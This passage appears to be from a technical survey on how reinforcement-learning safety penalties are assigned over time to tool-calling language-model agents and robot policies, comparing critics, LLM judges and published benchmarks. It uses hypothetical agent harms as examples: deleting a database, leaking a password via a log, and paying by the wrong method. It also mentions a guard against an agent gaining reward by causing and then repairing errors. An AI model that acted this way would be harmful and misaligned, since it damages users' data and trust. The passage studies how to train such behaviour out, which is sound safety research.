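Rare catastrophes are also hard to learn from. If one run in 1,000 ends in a catastrophe, fewer than 1% of groups of eight runs contain one, and the other groups provide no information about it. A group also provides no signal if every run in it ends in the same catastrophe with the same score.

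### How a critic reshapes the penalty

Li and colleagues replace the group comparison with a learned critic that makes one estimate per turn. Their method first calculates how much the outlook changed during turn $n$, then passes part of that change back to earlier turns:

$$\delta_n=r_n+\gamma V_{n+1}-V_n,\qquad A_n=\delta_n+\gamma g A_{n+1}$$

$V_n$ is the critic's estimate before the agent writes its message in turn $n$, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 (the paper calls it λ, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight). Li and colleagues found $\gamma=0.99$ and $g=0.9$ to be relatively stable and effective. With these values, 10% of a change is left after 20 turns.

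The table applies these settings to the run with the deleted database. An untrained critic predicts 0 everywhere, while an accurate one predicts almost no danger before the deletion and the full discounted penalty after it. The GRPO column uses a different scale, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Call | GRPO | Untrained critic | Accurate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
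| 11 | −2.65 | −0.35 | −0.82 |
| 12 (deletion) | −2.65 | −0.40 | −0.92 |
| 13 | −2.65 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 20 (test) | −2.65 | −1.00 | 0 |

With an untrained critic, the test that reveals the loss gets a larger penalty than the deletion that caused it. With an accurate critic, calls after the deletion get no penalty, but calls before it still get part of the penalty because $g$ carries the change in the critic's prediction backward. If $g$ were 0, only the deletion would be penalized.

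Li and colleagues tested their method on a simulated shop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can be impossible to recover. On Sokoban, GRPO training collapsed with both models they tried. Models trained with the turn-level critic earned average rewards of 2.29 and 3.74, compared with 1.93 and 2.90 with a token-level critic. In the shop, the turn-level critic improved reward by at most 0.03 over the token-level critic. Li and colleagues measured task reward, not irreversible mistakes, so the results support turn-level training in general more than any particular choice of how far back a safety penalty should reach.

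Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, use both units. Their critic has a discount of 0.95 per turn and 1 per token, and the method combines the two advantages:

$$A_{n,j}=A_n^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\left(A_{n,j}^{\text{token}}-\text{average over message } n\right)$$

where $j$ numbers the tokens in message $n$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the token part. Subtracting the average means that the token part only moves credit around within a message. The turn part alone determines how much of a later penalty reaches the message as a whole, however long the message is.

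### Penalising the calls responsible

A designer can also have another language model read the run and identify the calls at fault. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, keep the GRPO advantage and add a separate correction to individual actions. Before some scaling, the penalty for a faulty action is

$$\kappa\,\iota+(1-\kappa)\sum_c M_c\,a_c$$

Here $\iota$ is 1 if the action was an error in its own right, $M_c$ is the size of consequence $c$, and $a_c$ is the action's share of responsibility for it. The number $\kappa$ balances the error itself against its consequences. A permanent consequence counts twice as much as a reversible one.

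The penalty in this formula does not depend on how many calls separate a mistake from the harm. A mistake 30 calls before the harm gets the same penalty as a mistake one call before it, provided the judging model can trace the connection. To assess each action, the judging model is given only the information available to the agent at the time.

In the paper's example, a user wants a specific item and insists on paying by gift card. The agent selects the wrong item, checks its stock, continues after the shop reveals the mismatch, switches to the right item and then pays by credit card. The wrong selection and the failure to correct it share one penalty, and the payment gets its own. The stock check gets no extra penalty because the agent could not yet see the mistake. A fear radius of 3, counted back from the payment, would include the switch to the right item but miss the original mistake.

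Diao and colleagues also cap the total of these penalties in each run, so blaming more calls, unlike widening a fear radius, can't increase the total without limit. They limit the credit for repairing an error to a fraction of the penalty for causing it, so that the agent can't gain net reward by causing errors and then repairing them.

The method scored highest on five of six tool-use benchmarks at each of two model sizes. On ToolSandbox, the smaller model scored 76.4, compared with 68.2 for the next-best method. These benchmarks mostly measure whether the agent completes its task correctly. Several of the competing methods used different training environments, so the scores don't isolate the effect of placing penalties more precisely.

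### How far published safety signals reach

Several safety methods evaluate one tool call at a time. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises any tool call made in response to a malicious request and rewards the agent for asking the user before making a sensitive call. *ToolSafe* (2026) checks each proposed call before the agent executes it, and *SafeMCP* (2026) predicts whether the next state will be safe.

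Other methods evaluate the whole run. *RUBAS* (2026) scores complete runs on safe tool use, safe arguments to the tools, safe responses and helpfulness. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compares full runs and can rank an early refusal above a late abort. Timing then affects the score without any discount, but the score still applies to the whole run. The safety score ranges from 0 to 3, and a separate length penalty subtracts one point for every 400 tokens in a turn beyond the first 400. A 1,600-token turn therefore loses three points, the full range of the safety score.

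No published study appears to have varied the fear horizon of a tool-calling agent while keeping the rest of the training fixed. The closest is *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which compares a safety signal at one step with one spread over a whole run. Its agent plans household tasks for a simulated robot. When the agent violates a safety rule, the method returns the simulation to the responsible step and uses feedback from another model to obtain a safer action. The agent then trains on the safe and unsafe actions as a pair, without the feedback.

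The comparison method trains on pairs of complete runs, one safe and one unsafe. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed safely. "New objects" means the target objects differ from those in training.

| Training | Standard tasks | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Imitation of safe runs | 21.9% | 43.4% |
| Pairs of whole runs | 0% | 7.5% |
| Pairs at one step | 28.1% | 46.9% |

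The standard results match nine safe successes out of 32 tasks for one-step pairs, seven for imitation and none for whole-run pairs. The advantage of one-step pairs over imitation is therefore small, but their advantage over whole-run pairs is large and also appears with new objects.

Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to where the signal is applied, since two complete runs differ in many ways unrelated to safety. However, the one-step pairs also contain safe actions that the agent found only with help. The experiment therefore changes both the quality of the examples and the reach of the signal, and it doesn't test any reach between one step and the whole run.

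### Robot policies built on vision-language models

Vision-language-action models still control physical movement, so earlier results on robots apply to them more directly. Their designers also have to consider units, because the same discount per step can cover different lengths of time on different machines. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses control steps of 0.01 seconds for a simulated car, 0.02 for a robot arm and 0.1 for a small wheeled robot. A discount of 0.99 per step would halve a signal after 0.7 seconds for the car and 7 seconds for the wheeled robot.

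ShieldVLA trains a critic with the discounted safety-margin equation of Fisac and colleagues. The policy learns only from task reward where the critic's value is above a threshold, and elsewhere learns only to increase that value. On the wheeled robot, this version succeeded in 54% of runs with an average safety cost of 6.9, compared with 33% and 7.8 when the same critic was used as a penalty.

Tayal and Nambi usually train the critic on a graded danger score from a vision-language model. When they replaced that score with +1 for safe states and −5 for collisions, the wheeled robot's success rate fell from 54% to 31%, and its safety cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8. They attribute this to the critic reacting too early.

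A short calculation supports this. If the policy will collide in $n$ steps, the safety equation gives a value of $1-6\gamma^n$, which is negative whenever $\gamma^n$ is above one sixth. With a discount of 0.99, that covers the last 178 steps before a collision. The robot's training runs lasted at most 100 steps, so any run that ended in a collision would count as dangerous from the start. In an object-fetching task, however, the coarse signal raised the success rate from 49% to 60%, though it also raised the safety cost.

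Tayal and Nambi also varied the threshold with a fixed critic in the car task. Raising it from 0 to 0.15, which makes the critic intervene earlier, reduced the safety cost from 4.24 to 0.08 and hardly changed the success rate (42% against 41%). At the default threshold of 0.20, the success rate is 37% in this test but 32% in the main results, so the results should be treated cautiously. The car task also used a small controller, not a full vision-language-action model.

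### What carries over from robots and games

The main difference from the braking car is physical lead time. The car needs 25 m to stop, but an agent can avoid deleting a database right up until it sends the command. A check on that tool call is therefore early enough if it detects the danger, and a fear radius of 13 would mostly penalise the harmless calls before it.

Waiting is also usually safe for a software agent, so asking the user can serve as a recovery policy. This works less well if the environment keeps changing, for example while the agent has open trades.

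Some harmful tool calls can be reversed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for at a cost, and those that are permanent. A designer could reserve the strictest checks for permanent actions, which are often easier to list than a robot's dangerous states.

A one-call horizon is not enough when the last call looks harmless on its own. An agent might copy a password into a log at call 3 and publish the log at call 30. Publishing a log is normally fine, so a check has to cover the earlier calls too. Training also has to connect the harm to call 3, even though the agent could still have avoided it at call 29. The lead time here comes from missing information, and the designer can't work out its length from stopping distances or the delay $H^*$.

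Some problems from the earlier sections probably carry over to language-model agents. If an agent risks a serious error at every call, a critic with a long horizon can rate ordinary states as dangerous. Passing a warning back one token at a time would also be far slower than passing it back one step at a time through a robot's run.

Forgetting is also a plausible risk, because GRPO usually trains on fresh runs. The relapses that Lipton and colleagues saw in simple games are a reason to test for it, but they aren't evidence of how often it would happen, because a language model may retain more from its earlier training than a small Q-network does.
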